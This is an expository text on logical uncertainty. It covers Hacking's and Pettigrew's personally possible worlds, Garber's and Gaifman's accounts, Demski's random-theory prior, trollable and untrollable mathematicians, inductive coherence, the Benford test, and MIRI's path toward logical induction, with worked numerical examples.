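The main idea comes from the philosopher Ian Hacking. A Dutch book must lose the bettor money in every possible world, and Hacking proposed in 1967 that the worlds that count should be those possible for this person at this time, rather than the usual logically possible ones. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) develops the proposal and extends it to learning. A world is personally possible for an agent if the agent has not yet ruled it out by observing, remembering or reasoning. Seeing a goat rules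 out the worlds with no goat there, and finishing a truth table rules out the worlds in which the formula has some other value.

For the agent with the five-state machine, worlds in which the machine halts within the next thousand steps are personally possible until the agent runs those steps. Its credence of 0.3 is the weight it gives to them. Running the steps eliminates these worlds, and the agent rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. This gives the same 0.14 as before and provides a reason for it.

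The eliminated worlds were never logically possible. In each one, at least one step of the machine's run would have to break the rules in its table. The agent could not exclude these worlds earlier because it had not looked at the steps. Pettigrew's own example is a world in which the axioms of arithmetic are true but there are only finitely many primes. Unlike the nonstandard models of PA, such impossible worlds allow an agent to be uncertain about the pi digit.

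Philosophers who accept impossible worlds disagree about what these worlds are. Takashi Yagisawa takes them to be as concrete as the world around us, and Mark Jago constructs them from positive and negative facts. Another option is to treat them as sets of sentences. Pettigrew does not choose between these views, because the account only requires each world to assign true or false to every sentence in which the agent has a credence. For the machine, a line in a table is enough if it marks "halts within a thousand steps" as true and "never halts" as false, and it doesn't have to describe the faulty run in detail.

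If we replace logically possible worlds with personally possible ones, the Dutch book argument supports a weaker rule, which Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism. The agent's credences must be a weighted average of the patterns of true and false that it has not ruled out, so the rule's requirements depend on what the agent has noticed. Pettigrew shows this with three abstract sentences, which we can turn into sentences about programs. Let M be a program, and let S be a program that searches for a PA proof that M never halts. S halts if it finds one. Let A be "M halts", B be "S halts", and C be "at least one of M and S halts".

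Suppose first that the agent has not noticed any connection between the three sentences, perhaps because it has only long formal versions of them. It then considers all eight combinations of true and false possible, so any three credences are acceptable. The agent could give 0.5 to A and only 0.3 to C. A bookmaker could then sell it a ticket on A, buy one from it on C, and be sure of a profit. But the agent still considers it possible that A is true and C is false, in which case it would win.

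Next, the agent notices that C means "A or B". Four patterns remain: both programs halt, only M halts, only S halts, or neither does. The agent's credence in C must now be at least as large as the larger of its credences in A and B, and no larger than their sum.

Finally, the agent notices that M and S can't both halt. If M halts, PA proves that it does. PA could then also prove that M never halts only if PA were inconsistent, a possibility the agent has already dismissed. Three patterns remain, and the agent's credence in C must equal the sum of its other two credences. The ordinary addition rule therefore applies once the agent has done this reasoning.

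Pettigrew also works out how the credences should move at this last step. Suppose that before it, the agent gives 1/4 to A, 2/3 to B and 3/4 to C. Only one set of weights on the four patterns produces these numbers:

| Pattern | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 2/12 | 0 |
| Only M halts | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Only S halts | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither halts | 3/12 | 3/10 |

The agent removes the first pattern and divides the other weights by 10/12. Its credence in A falls from 0.25 to 0.10, in B from about 0.67 to 0.60, and in C from 0.75 to 0.70. The ordinary updating rule could not produce this result, because it conditions on a sentence, and the agent had not assigned a credence to any sentence saying that A and B exclude each other. Pettigrew calls the more general rule superconditioning, and proves that an agent who plans to update in any other way is open to a sure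 loss across its personally possible worlds. However, when all eight patterns are open, different sets of weights can fit the same three credences, so the rule can give different updates.

### Learning that one thing implies another

In 1983, the philosopher Daniel Garber approached logical uncertainty through a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity gives the right figure, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. Yet they had been certain of the shift for decades, and conditioning on something that already has probability 1 leaves all other probabilities unchanged.

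Garber's answer was that the physicists had learned a fact about logic, namely that the theory implies the shift. He represented this fact by a new basic sentence, "the theory implies the shift", with its own credence. It differs from "if the theory is true, the shift occurs", which anyone certain of the shift already accepts. Suppose that a physicist in 1915 is certain of the shift and has these credences:

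| | The theory implies the shift | The theory does not imply it |
|---|---|---|
| The theory is true | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The theory is false | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Her credence in the theory is 0.3. When she learns that the implication holds, only the first column remains, and her credence in the theory rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

The same method applies to the five-state machine. Let T describe the machine's table and its condition after 10,000 steps. The agent is certain of T and gives 0.3 to the new sentence "T implies a halt within the next thousand steps". Running the steps shows that this sentence is false, and conditioning on that lowers the agent's credence that the machine halts from 0.4 to 0.14. On Garber's account, the agent is unsure what follows from a description it fully accepts, which is very close to the definition of logical uncertainty.

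Garber kept all the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not", and added one for implication: the agent must give probability 0 to the case where A and "A implies B" are both true but B is false. This still requires the agent to recognize every truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not", which is a lot to ask. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a first-year logic student who has just learned truth tables is working on Peirce's law, which says that if "if p then q" implies p, then p is true. It seems reasonable for the student to become more confident after completing each of the table's four rows. The truth table for a formula with 300 basic sentences has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but Garber's agent must already be certain of the formula if it is true in every row.

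Pettigrew finds another gap, which is that someone who gives credences to A, B and "A implies B" may not yet understand how the third sentence relates to the other two. To learn this, she has to rule out the case that Garber's added rule forbids, but none of her three sentences is true, or false, in exactly that case. Adding a sentence that describes the case raises the same problem, because she would first have to understand the new sentence. Pettigrew concludes that a complete account needs both learning by conditioning on a sentence and learning by eliminating worlds directly.

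### Coherence in a small area, or by degrees

In a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, Haim Gaifman proposed that an agent's credences need to be coherent only over a limited set of sentences that it can survey. For the five-state machine, the set might contain "halts within the next thousand steps", "halts later", "never halts" and their combinations. The credences 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 are coherent within this set. Disproving the first sentence takes a thousand intermediate sentences, each describing one step, and these lie outside the set. Running the machine adds them to the set, and the agent must then give the first sentence probability 0.

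On this view, all the ordinary rules of probability still hold, but only within the set. An agent can check whether it obeys them as long as the set is small. Three unrelated basic sentences can be true or false in eight combinations, but forty have more than a trillion. It is also hard to say which set an agent is using at a given moment. Pettigrew thinks Hacking's approach has an advantage because it doesn't have to confine all of an agent's reasoning at a given time to one reduced language.

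In 2012, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane discussed several ways of applying personal probability to mathematics. One was to measure how incoherent an agent is, not only whether it is coherent. A simple measure is the bookmaker's guaranteed profit divided by the total face value of the tickets, with the tickets chosen to make this ratio as large as possible. The earlier agent, which priced "halts" at 0.40 and "never halts" at 0.70, loses 10 cents on two one-dollar tickets, so its incoherence is 0.05. A much more incoherent agent that priced both at 0.90 would lose 80 cents, which gives 0.40.

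For the five-state machine, the degree of incoherence depends on which losses count as guaranteed. A bookmaker who has run the machine to the end can buy the ticket on "the machine halts" for 40 cents and collect a dollar, so this ticket alone gives an incoherence of 0.60. After the agent's thousand steps, the ticket costs about 14 cents and the incoherence rises to 0.86. A bookmaker who knows only that one of the agent's three possibilities must be true can't make a sure profit before or after those steps, so for this bookmaker the incoherence stays at 0. Degrees of incoherence are useful for comparing agents, but we still have to decide which worlds count as possible.

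### Does a sure loss show that the agent is irrational?

An agent that assigns probability 0.40 to a sentence and 0.70 to its negation can find its mistake by adding the two numbers. It is irrational under all of these accounts, provided that it knows the second sentence is the negation of the first. An agent that assigns probability one half to the claim about the digit of pi can't find its mistake without an enormous calculation. Someone who thinks both agents are irrational has to explain why the amount of computation needed to find the mistake doesn't matter.

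Pettigrew argues that it does matter, by asking which losses we are willing to call irrational. Someone who backs a losing horse does worse than if she had kept her money, but her bet may still have been reasonable. Even a choice that does worse in every way things could really have been may not be irrational. Stokely Carmichael, the American civil rights leader, later took the name Kwame Ture. Suppose someone who doesn't know this buys a ticket on "Carmichael was a protégé of Ella Baker" for 80 cents and sells one on "Ture was a protégé of Ella Baker" for 20 cents. The two tickets always pay the same, so she is certain to lose 60 cents. Since she had no evidence that the names belong to one man, she seems uninformed rather than irrational. Pettigrew takes rationality to mean doing the best one can with limited resources and from a limited perspective. If so, an agent whose loss shows up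 only after a calculation she hasn't done is no more irrational than the ticket buyer.

A serious reply is that the person who bets on Carmichael and Ture needs a fact from outside, while the agent with a program's text already has everything that determines the answer and only has to think. The philosopher Declan Smithies has defended the view that rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about empirical matters. One argument for this view is that we should believe whatever we have reason to believe, and that the truth of a logical truth is itself a reason to believe it. Defenders can accept that no human meets this standard and still hold that it describes ideal rationality. The view also fits how people treat their own calculations. Someone who has worked out the digit thinks she has corrected her earlier probability of one half, a correction that a logically omniscient agent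 would not have needed.

But an ideal of this kind is different from a criticism of a particular agent. To criticize the agent, we have to identify something it should have done differently with what it had. It couldn't have refused just the losing bets, because it didn't know which ones they were, but it should have avoided offering everybody the same price. If a stranger with a large computer is eager to buy the ticket on "odd" for 50 cents, her eagerness is evidence that the digit is odd, and the agent should raise its price or decline to trade. The same advice applies to coins. Someone who had secretly looked at a thousand tossed coins could also make 500 dollars from an agent that priced every one of them at 50 cents, but we wouldn't conclude that one half had been the wrong credence for a coin the agent couldn't see.

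The cases still differ, because the winning bets on the coins depend on how they landed, while the winning bets on the digits are the same in every logically possible world. Defenders of omniscience rely on this difference. However, it shows that the agent is irrational only if the logically possible worlds are the right ones to use, which Hacking denied. So the sure-loss argument can't settle the dispute, because each side has to choose its worlds before applying it.

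Economists face a similar question about arbitrage, which is riskless profit from inconsistent prices. A market's prices may be inconsistent in a way nobody could work out before the market closes. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, uses probability theory and the theory of algorithms to model fair bets on unproved mathematical statements, and discusses models of arbitrage in which traders have limited computational resources. If the bookmaker is limited in the same way, a price counts as a mistake only when someone with realistic computing power could exploit it. Logical induction turns a condition of this kind into a formal standard.

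Defenders of omniscience can also argue from accuracy instead of betting. One way to measure an agent's inaccuracy is to square each credence's distance from the truth and add up the results. If an agent gives 0.40 to "halts" and 0.70 to "never halts", its total inaccuracy is 0.85 if the program halts and 0.25 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.35 and 0.65 would have lowered these totals to 0.845 and 0.245, and the agent could have known this without running anything. This argument avoids the objection that one can always refuse to bet. But Pettigrew shows that it depends on the choice of worlds just as the betting argument does. If the pi digit is odd, credences of 1 in odd and 0 in even are more accurate than one half in each in every logically possible world. But the digit is even in some of the worlds the agent has not ruled out, and there the same credences of 1 and 0 would be much less accurate.

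### When an agent should have computed more

If an agent needs to be coherent only over worlds it has not ruled out, it could avoid all criticism by never reasoning. Pettigrew's answer, which Hacking had already suggested, uses a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 and that Savage seems to have known in 1954. Suppose an agent can get some information before making a decision without giving anything up, and will update on it in the standard way. By its own present credences, it never expects to do worse by getting the information, and it expects to do better if the information might change its decision. If the agent has to give something up to get the information, it should do so as long as the loss is smaller than the expected gain.

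Suppose someone offers to sell the agent with the five-state machine a ticket that costs 5 dollars and pays 10 dollars if the machine halts, and the offer stays open while the agent runs its thousand steps. At a credence of 0.4, the ticket is worth 4 dollars to the agent, so without running the steps it would decline and gain nothing. If it runs them, it expects with probability 0.3 to see the machine halt, buy the ticket and make 5 dollars. Otherwise its credence falls to 0.14 and it declines. The thousand steps are therefore worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.50 dollars. If they cost 10 cents, the agent should run them, and we can criticize it for not doing so. If they cost 2 dollars, it should decline the ticket without running them. Savage's bettor likewise should not compute the digit when doing so costs more than the prize.

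A similar result holds for accuracy. Before running the steps, the agent expects its credence that the machine halts to have an inaccuracy of 0.24 if it doesn't run them and about 0.09 if it does. The machine does halt, but much later, so running the steps raises the actual inaccuracy from 0.36 to about 0.73. The theorem is about what an agent can expect in advance, so a particular calculation can still move the agent further from the truth.

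This explains why we excuse some logical ignorance but not all of it. Pettigrew has taught one of De Morgan's laws many times and could confirm it with almost no effort, so any doubt would be hard to excuse. A student who has just learned about truth tables would have to work much harder to do the same check. We don't need a fixed boundary between obvious and difficult truths, because the effort needed to reach each one varies from person to person. The philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper object that Hacking's account doesn't capture what ordinary people can and cannot infer. Pettigrew accepts that it doesn't explain how people reach a logical conclusion, and suggests that it could be combined with Bjerring and Skipper's model of how they do.

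Deciding whether to compute also takes computation. In the ticket example, it took only a few lines of arithmetic, but in chess, estimating the value of another minute of thought may be nearly as hard as choosing the move. An agent that always worked out the value of thinking before thinking would never start, so at some point it has to rely on habits or rules of thumb that it hasn't checked.

Pettigrew's account preserves a version of the demand for omniscience. Reasoning is effortless for an agent with no limits on computing or memory, so it should learn every logical truth. Observing the world still takes effort, so the agent need not know every empirical fact. Pettigrew thus reaches Smithies's distinction between logic and experience by a different route. Knowing every logical truth about programs, though, requires more than effortless reasoning. If the agent must answer after finitely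 many steps, some theorems will always remain unproved. Mercier and colleagues show that no computable assignment over PA is coherent, so the agent would have to do something that no computer can, however fast.

Sinan Dogramaci worries that rules like Personal Probabilism are empty, because for any sentence, there might be someone who has not ruled out that it is false. Pettigrew replies that this only shows there is no sentence of which everyone must be certain. Each person must still be certain of whatever their own reasoning has established, and someone can break that rule. For example, a person might complete a proof and, through some malfunction, be left with a credence of 0.5 in its conclusion.

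The other objection is that the rule may still be too demanding. An agent might have ruled out every world in which a sentence is false without realizing it. Pettigrew thinks this can't happen, because an agent rules out worlds through its own thinking. That is plausible for a single proof, but less so when many separate pieces of reasoning each rule out a few worlds and together leave none in which the sentence is false. Personal Probabilism also requires all of an agent's credences to fit together as a weighted average of the remaining patterns. With forty sentences, there may be a trillion patterns, and checking the fit could take more computation than the agent has. A bounded agent may therefore need Gaifman's restriction to a small set of sentences even after adopting Hacking's worlds.

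None of these accounts explains why the agent should have started with 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. Another agent could start with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, run the same thousand steps, and end with a credence of 1/3, rather than 1/7, that the machine halts. Both agents would satisfy every rule in this section. Their disagreement matters if mathematicians want to publish such probabilities. In 1993, Doron Zeilberger predicted a future of "semi-rigorous" proofs, in which a paper might report that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999 and that certainty would cost another 10 billion dollars. MacFie argues that such proofs would be inherently subjective.

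## What should such probabilities satisfy, and how were the first ones computed?

Two agents can obey every rule so far and still disagree about whether a program halts, so we need further rules to tell sensible credences from arbitrary ones. In 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* proposed two. First, credences should respect logical relations between sentences even before anyone knows whether the sentences are true. "This program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" can't both be true, so an agent should not give 0.9 to both, even if it has no time to run the program. Second, credences should match observed frequencies where truth values look random. If about a tenth of the computed digits of pi are 7s, an agent that knows no shortcut for finding digit number 10¹⁰⁰ should give about 0.1 to the claim that it is a 7.

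An agent can meet one demand and fail the other. If it gives 0.9 to "odd" and 0.1 to "even" for every program, its probabilities sum to 1, as logic requires, but they are badly wrong if only half of the programs it has run gave odd outputs. An agent that uses only frequencies has to decide which programs to compare with. Suppose 90% of the short programs it has run gave odd outputs, and 90% of the programs by one author gave even outputs. For a short program by that author, it might take the probability of "odd" from the first group and the probability of "even" from the second, giving 0.9 to both even though they should sum to 1.

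### Building a random theory

An early method for producing such probabilities came from Abram Demski in 2012. Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, builds up a theory one random sentence at a time:

1. Draw a sentence at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones.
2. Keep it unless it contradicts the sentences kept so far.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process eventually keeps it. If the kept sentences already imply A, the process can't later keep anything that contradicts A, so it will keep A when it eventually draws it. The process therefore keeps every theorem, no contradictions, and exactly one of A and "not A" for any sentence A, which makes the resulting probabilities coherent.

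We can work out by hand the case of a language with only four sentences about a program M. Suppose each extra symbol halves a sentence's weight, as in Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop. Suppose also that the first sentence below takes one symbol, the next two take two each, and the last takes three.

| Sentence | Chance of drawing it |
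|---|---|
| M halts | 4/9 |
| M never halts | 2/9 |
| M halts after an even number of steps | 2/9 |
| M does not halt after an even number of steps | 1/9 |

In one possible run, the process draws "M halts" and keeps it, then draws "M never halts" and discards it. Next it draws "M does not halt after an even number of steps" and keeps that. This settles all four sentences, and in this run M halts after an odd number of steps.

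To get the probability that M halts, we go through the possible first draws:

- If "M halts" comes first (4/9), M halts.
- If "M never halts" comes first (2/9), M doesn't halt.
- If the "even" sentence comes first (2/9), it implies that M halts.
- If the "not even" sentence comes first (1/9), the process still has to choose between "M halts" and "M never halts", whose weights are two to one, so M halts with chance 2/3.

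The total is 4/9 + 2/9 + 2/27 = 20/27, or about 0.74. The same method gives 14/27, or about 0.52, for "M halts after an even number of steps". This is below 0.74, as it should be, because the sentence implies M halts.

Demski's prior therefore supplies the starting credences that the earlier accounts did not specify, but the numbers depend on notation. If the language had a one-symbol sentence for "M never halts" and needed an extra "not" to say that M halts, the probability that M halts would drop to 13/27, or about 0.48.

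In the full language, no program can carry out step 2 exactly, so Demski's approximation runs the process many times, stopping each run when it reaches A or "not A". Each run searches for contradictions for a limited time, which increases with each new run, and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. The share of runs that end in A approaches the true probability of A.

These early, imperfect runs are the useful ones for a bounded agent. Suppose M halts, but only after a very long time. If the process starts from the axioms of PA, "M never halts" contradicts those axioms, so the exact probability that M halts is 1. Until the search is long enough to find the contradiction, some runs still include "M never halts", so the agent's credence that M halts stays between 0 and 1.

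Soares (2016) points out in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that an agent using the original process also can't condition on PA being true. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, and a process that starts with no axioms and treats these independently has probability 0 of ending up with all of them.

The prior also fails the second demand, a problem that Paul Christiano raised at the 2013 workshop. Suppose the process starts from the statement that exactly nine of ten programs output 1, and nothing else distinguishes the programs. The sensible credence that any given program outputs 1 is 0.9. But the process is about equally likely to draw "program 1 outputs 1" and its negation. If it settles the programs in order, program 1 outputs 1 with probability 0.5. For program 2 the probability is 0.75, because it can be the exception that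 doesn't output 1 only if program 1 was not, and for program 5 it is 0.97. The process tends to draw short sentences first, so the programs with the shortest names are the most likely exceptions. In Hahn's example, 90% of 10¹⁰⁰ unrelated statements are true, but the ones with the shortest descriptions still get a credence of only about 0.5.

### A wish-list, and a tractable compromise

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Marcus Hutter and three colleagues listed the properties they wanted and proved that some probability assignments have them. They required that an agent be able to confirm general hypotheses. They also studied how to extend probabilities for a few sentences to all the others. Many extensions are usually possible, and they recommended the one that adds the least information to a chosen prior.

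Another requirement, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, is that only impossible things should have probability 0. In its strong form, every sentence that is true in some model must have a probability above 0. If PA is consistent, this conflicts with Gaifman's condition, because the 372-state machine described earlier halts in some nonstandard models, but Gaifman's condition requires the statement that it halts to have probability 0. Hutter and colleagues therefore use a weaker form, which counts only models where, roughly, every object has a name. Their constructions show that suitable probabilities exist, but don't show how a bounded agent could calculate them. For arithmetic, an agent would even have to know every truth to satisfy Gaifman's condition.

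Christiano gave up full consistency instead. According to MIRI's announcement, his 2014 report proposes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences and updates them in a reasonable amount of time. It relaxes the logical constraints to suit a reasoner with limited computation. Hahn describes a similar setting from the workshop, in which a mathematician's credences need to be coherent only over a finite set of sentences, as in Gaifman's 2004 proposal. Christiano suggested choosing the assignment that maximizes a quantity like entropy while satisfying such constraints. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its credence over the possibilities.

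*Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, an online post, works through a simple version of this idea. The agent proves what it can in the time it has and spreads its credence evenly over every pattern of true and false that remains. Let A, B and C say that a program outputs 0, 1 and 2, and suppose that exactly one of them is true. The agent discovers this in stages:

| What the agent proves next | Patterns left | Credence in A |
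|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 | 1/2 |
| At least one of A, B and C is true | 7 | 4/7 |
| A and B are not both true | 5 | 2/5 |
| A and C are not both true | 4 | 1/4 |
| B and C are not both true | 3 | 1/3 |

A doesn't appear in the last theorem, but learning the theorem changes the agent's credence in A. If the program outputs 0, the agent's credence in the right answer falls from 4/7 to 1/4, even though everything the agent learns is true.

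Spreading probability evenly also ignores frequencies. If the agent has proved nothing that connects 1,001 programs and sees the first thousand output 1, its credence that the last one will output 1 is still exactly 1/2.

### Misleading an agent with true theorems

In the table, the order of the theorems affects the agent's intermediate credences. *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, a post from January 2018, proves that someone who controls this order can push a computable Bayesian's credence in many sentences up or down as far as they like. In the simplest case, the agent's credences are computable, obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and never give probability 0 to anything still possible. The agent conditions on each theorem it is shown.

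Suppose a troll wants to lower the agent's credence in A:

1. The troll looks for a theorem B to which the agent gives a credence of at most 3/4 on the assumption that A is true. One always exists. The agent's credences given A are themselves computable, so the troll can build the program d described earlier from them, and the agent will give the correct statement about d's output at most 3/4.
2. The troll shows the agent "if A then B". This is a theorem because B is.
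3. The agent rules out the case where A is true and B is false. This removes at least a quarter of the weight it had given to A and none of the weight it had given to "not A".

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of A by at most 3/4. Starting from a credence of 0.5, eight rounds lower it to about 0.09 or less. The troll can then reverse direction with theorems of the form "if not A then C". If each round changes the odds by exactly this factor, sixteen rounds raise the credence to about 0.91. The troll never says anything false. It can continue forever if PA neither proves nor refutes A, and otherwise it only has to withhold the proof.

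The 2018 post shows that an agent can still be trolled even if it conditions on the fact that a sentence has a proof, instead of on the sentence itself.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior that resists it, found by Sam Eisenstat, another MIRI researcher. The agent conditions on the fact that its source announced "if A then B" next. Its prior assumes that the source works much like Demski's process, drawing sentences at random with fixed weights and announcing each one unless it contradicts earlier announcements. The agent's credence in A is the probability that the source will eventually announce A.

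However long a troll has been talking, A could be the next announcement unless it contradicts the earlier ones. If A's weight is 1/100, the agent's credence in A can't fall below 1/100 until the announcements contradict A. Similarly, the weight of "not A" limits how high that credence can rise. The agent's credences also converge, because only the consistency of finitely many short sentences has much effect on its credence in A, and each combination of them can go from consistent to inconsistent only once.

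The agent can calculate these credences because it checks only for contradictions that follow from "and", "or" and "not", which a truth table can find. Its credences become fully coherent in the limit if the source eventually announces every logical truth, but they need not be accurate in the meantime. A sentence of thirty symbols might have a weight of about one in a billion, so a troll could still move the agent's credence in it a long way.

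### Inductive coherence

In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues constrain a procedure's credences before the limit by placing conditions on endless lists of sentences. A list is quickly computable if a program can write its nth sentence within a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Let Pₙ(A) be the procedure's credence in A at stage n. The procedure is inductively coherent if:

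1. Its credence in a plain contradiction approaches 0.
2. For any quickly computable list in which PA proves that each sentence implies the next, Pₙ(Aₙ) converges.
3. For any three quickly computable lists where PA proves, for each n, that exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true, Pₙ(Aₙ) + Pₙ(Bₙ) + Pₙ(Cₙ) approaches 1.

For example, let Aₙ be the sentence that the digit of pi at position 10^10^…^10, a tower of n tens, is odd. Let Bₙ be the sentence that this digit is even, and let Cₙ be a contradiction. A program can write these sentences quickly, but the digits soon become infeasible to compute. Even so, the third condition makes the credences in Aₙ and Bₙ add up to nearly 1 once n is large enough.

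Several other guarantees follow. If PA proves that Aₙ and Bₙ are equivalent for every n, the difference between the procedure's credences in them approaches 0. We can show this by applying the third condition to Aₙ, "not Aₙ" and a contradiction, then to Bₙ, "not Aₙ" and a contradiction, and subtracting one result from the other. Credences approach 1 along a quickly computable list of theorems, even if the lengths of the proofs grow far faster than the list, and approach 0 along a quickly computable list of mutually exclusive sentences. Because a list may repeat a single sentence forever, the credence in every sentence converges, and the limits form a coherent assignment.

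Garrabrant and colleagues show that a modified version of Demski's prior has all these properties. It starts from the axioms and draws random programs instead of random sentences, treating each program's output as a list of claims. At stage n it draws 2ⁿ programs, runs each for 2ⁿ steps, and accepts a program's claims if it finds no contradiction in proofs of length up to 2ⁿ. It also rejects a set of claims if adding some sentence and adding its negation each lead to a contradiction within that limit.

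Drawing programs matters because one draw can add a whole list of statements. Suppose a 100-bit program prints a quickly computable list of theorems. Each draw picks this program with probability about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so by stage 110 the procedure can expect to have drawn it about a thousand times. True theorems never contradict one another, so the procedure accepts this list once it can detect the contradictions in rival lists. It then believes theorems it has not had time to prove.

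Inductive coherence still allows an agent to assign probability 0.9 to "odd" and 0.1 to "even" for every digit in the example. Garrabrant and colleagues say they have no reason to expect it to produce a probability of 1/10 for "digit number 10¹⁰⁰ of pi is a 7".

### The Benford test

A separate line of work addressed the second demand. Any machine that searches through all proofs will eventually assign 1 or 0 to a sentence that the axioms prove or disprove, so its final probability for one sentence reveals little about how well it guesses before finding a proof. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of posts that led to the Benford test, proposes giving the machine harder and harder sentences as it gets more time, and checking whether its probabilities converge to a sensible number.

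In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) use questions about the first digits of enormous powers of 3. In their notation, 3↑3 is 3³ = 27, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a power tower of 3s that is 7,625,597,484,987 levels high. The nth sentence says that the number with n arrows starts with the digit 1. This is false for the first two numbers, and people will probably never know whether it is true for the third.

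All these numbers are powers of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, which gives digit d a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/d). A number starts with 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is below log₁₀(2), about 0.30103. For successive powers of 3, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, six of the first twenty powers of 3 start with 1. A machine passes the Benford test if its credence in the nth sentence approaches log₁₀(2) as n grows and it answers within a set time.

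Anyone could pass by writing 0.30103 into the program, so the real aim is a general method. The figure 0.301 is also the right answer only if no quick rule picks out some of the sentences and predicts them better. To make this exact, Garrabrant and colleagues define an irreducible pattern with probability p. Every sentence in the pattern must be provable or disprovable, and a program must be able to recognize members quickly. Let any quick test program, k bits long, select some of the sentences, and let r be the fraction of true ones among the first m it selects. There must then be one constant c such that, for every test and every m of at least 3,

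|r − p| < c · k · √(log log m) / √m

Independent tosses of a biased coin satisfy this with probability 1. Nobody has proved that the Benford sentences do, so the claim that the algorithm passes the original test rests on a conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that it finds the right probability for every irreducible pattern.

To choose a credence for sentence number N in a list of all sentences, the algorithm does the following:

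1. It considers each candidate p among 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1.
2. It goes through all short programs Y that pick out a class of sentences containing number N. Each class is a possible objection to p.
3. For each Y, it looks for a short program X that picks out another class containing N, so that the frequency of truths in the overlap is close to p. It uses only sentences that a proof search has had time to settle.
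4. It gives the pair a score, which is the larger of X's length and the mismatch |F − p| · √Q / (length of Y · √(log log Q)). Here Q is the number of settled sentences and F is the fraction of them that are true.
5. For each Y it takes the lowest score that any X achieves, and then takes the highest of these over all Y. It outputs the candidate p for which this final score is lowest.

Suppose the Benford sentences are an irreducible pattern and a short program Z picks out exactly those sentences. If the candidate is very close to the true probability, choosing Z as X answers every objection, so the score stays below a fixed bound. If the candidate is off by 0.05, Z serves as the objection, and for any short X the mismatch grows without limit as more sentences are settled, though it may grow slowly. If Z is 100 bits long, the mismatch is only about 0.3 after a million settled sentences and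 about 270 after a trillion.

The algorithm's running time is at most a constant times T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N), where T(N) is the time it allows for each program and proof search. The factor N⁴ comes from trying about N candidates, N programs Y, N programs X and N earlier sentences. For sentence number 1,000, that is about a trillion simulations. A physical computer could settle only two of the Benford sentences, and neither is true, so the result concerns machines with far more time than any computer will have.

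### Why the two solutions did not combine

The Benford algorithm bases its credence in a sentence on the classes the sentence belongs to, and doesn't link that credence to its credences in sentences that imply or exclude it. If "odd" and "even" both form irreducible patterns, their frequencies add up to 1 and so, in the limit, do the credences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove much less outside such patterns. Adding pairs of "not"s to a theorem gives an endless list of equivalent sentences, and the credences along this list approach 1. They don't know whether the credences converge when the list starts from a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes, so the algorithm may have no coherent limit.

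The modified Demski prior has the opposite weakness. It accepts or rejects whole lists of claims, and a list's chances depend on the lengths of the programs that print it. Whether a tenth of the earlier digits were 7s doesn't directly affect those chances.

Frequencies can also mislead an agent that doesn't know how the computations are related. Suppose computations come in batches of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. All the computations in a batch give the same output, which is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and the results arrive only when the batch is over. The right credence at the start of each batch is 1/2. But if the batch of 1,000 gave all 1s, a forecaster who always predicts 1 has been right at least 1,000 times out of 1,111. A method that trusts forecasters according to their past accuracy will follow this one, even though the 1,111 results amount to only four coin tosses. Soares explains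 that a standard method of this kind, the exponentially weighted average, fails in an environment like this.

Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor addressed the problem in a 2016 paper on learning with unlimited delays. As MIRI summarizes it, their algorithm compares forecasters on sparse series of predictions, in which each result arrives before the next prediction. This prevents a long batch of predictions made before any results arrive from counting a thousand times. The algorithm's predictions converge to the best possible ones, but only if one of the available forecasters already makes them, and the paper gives very weak bounds on how long this takes.

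In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy sent outside academics work that included that paper and *Inductive Coherence*, but not the 2015 Benford paper. In its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* noted that the algorithm's running time is double-exponential, growing roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. The same reviewer asked how an agent could be assured that an early credence is close to the final one, and suspected that no program could decide this. Another wanted natural examples where the algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier methods don't. A reviewer of the paper on delays found gaps in the main proof but thought the authors could fix them, and a second thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Open Philanthropy described most of the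 work it had reviewed, including papers on other subjects, as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive".

Soares replied that Taylor had posted clarifications of the proof, and agreed that neither paper was very compelling alone. On running time, he argued that existing ideal methods of induction are not computable, so a double-exponential one is progress. This is a fair answer to the complaint about speed, but it leaves open how far an agent should trust the number it has at stage n, as does the Benford algorithm. Soares found it interesting that simple methods for the two demands did not fit together. Attempts to combine them led later that year to logical induction, a single criterion that, according to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), meets both.

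## What can a bounded reasoner learn about whether programs halt?

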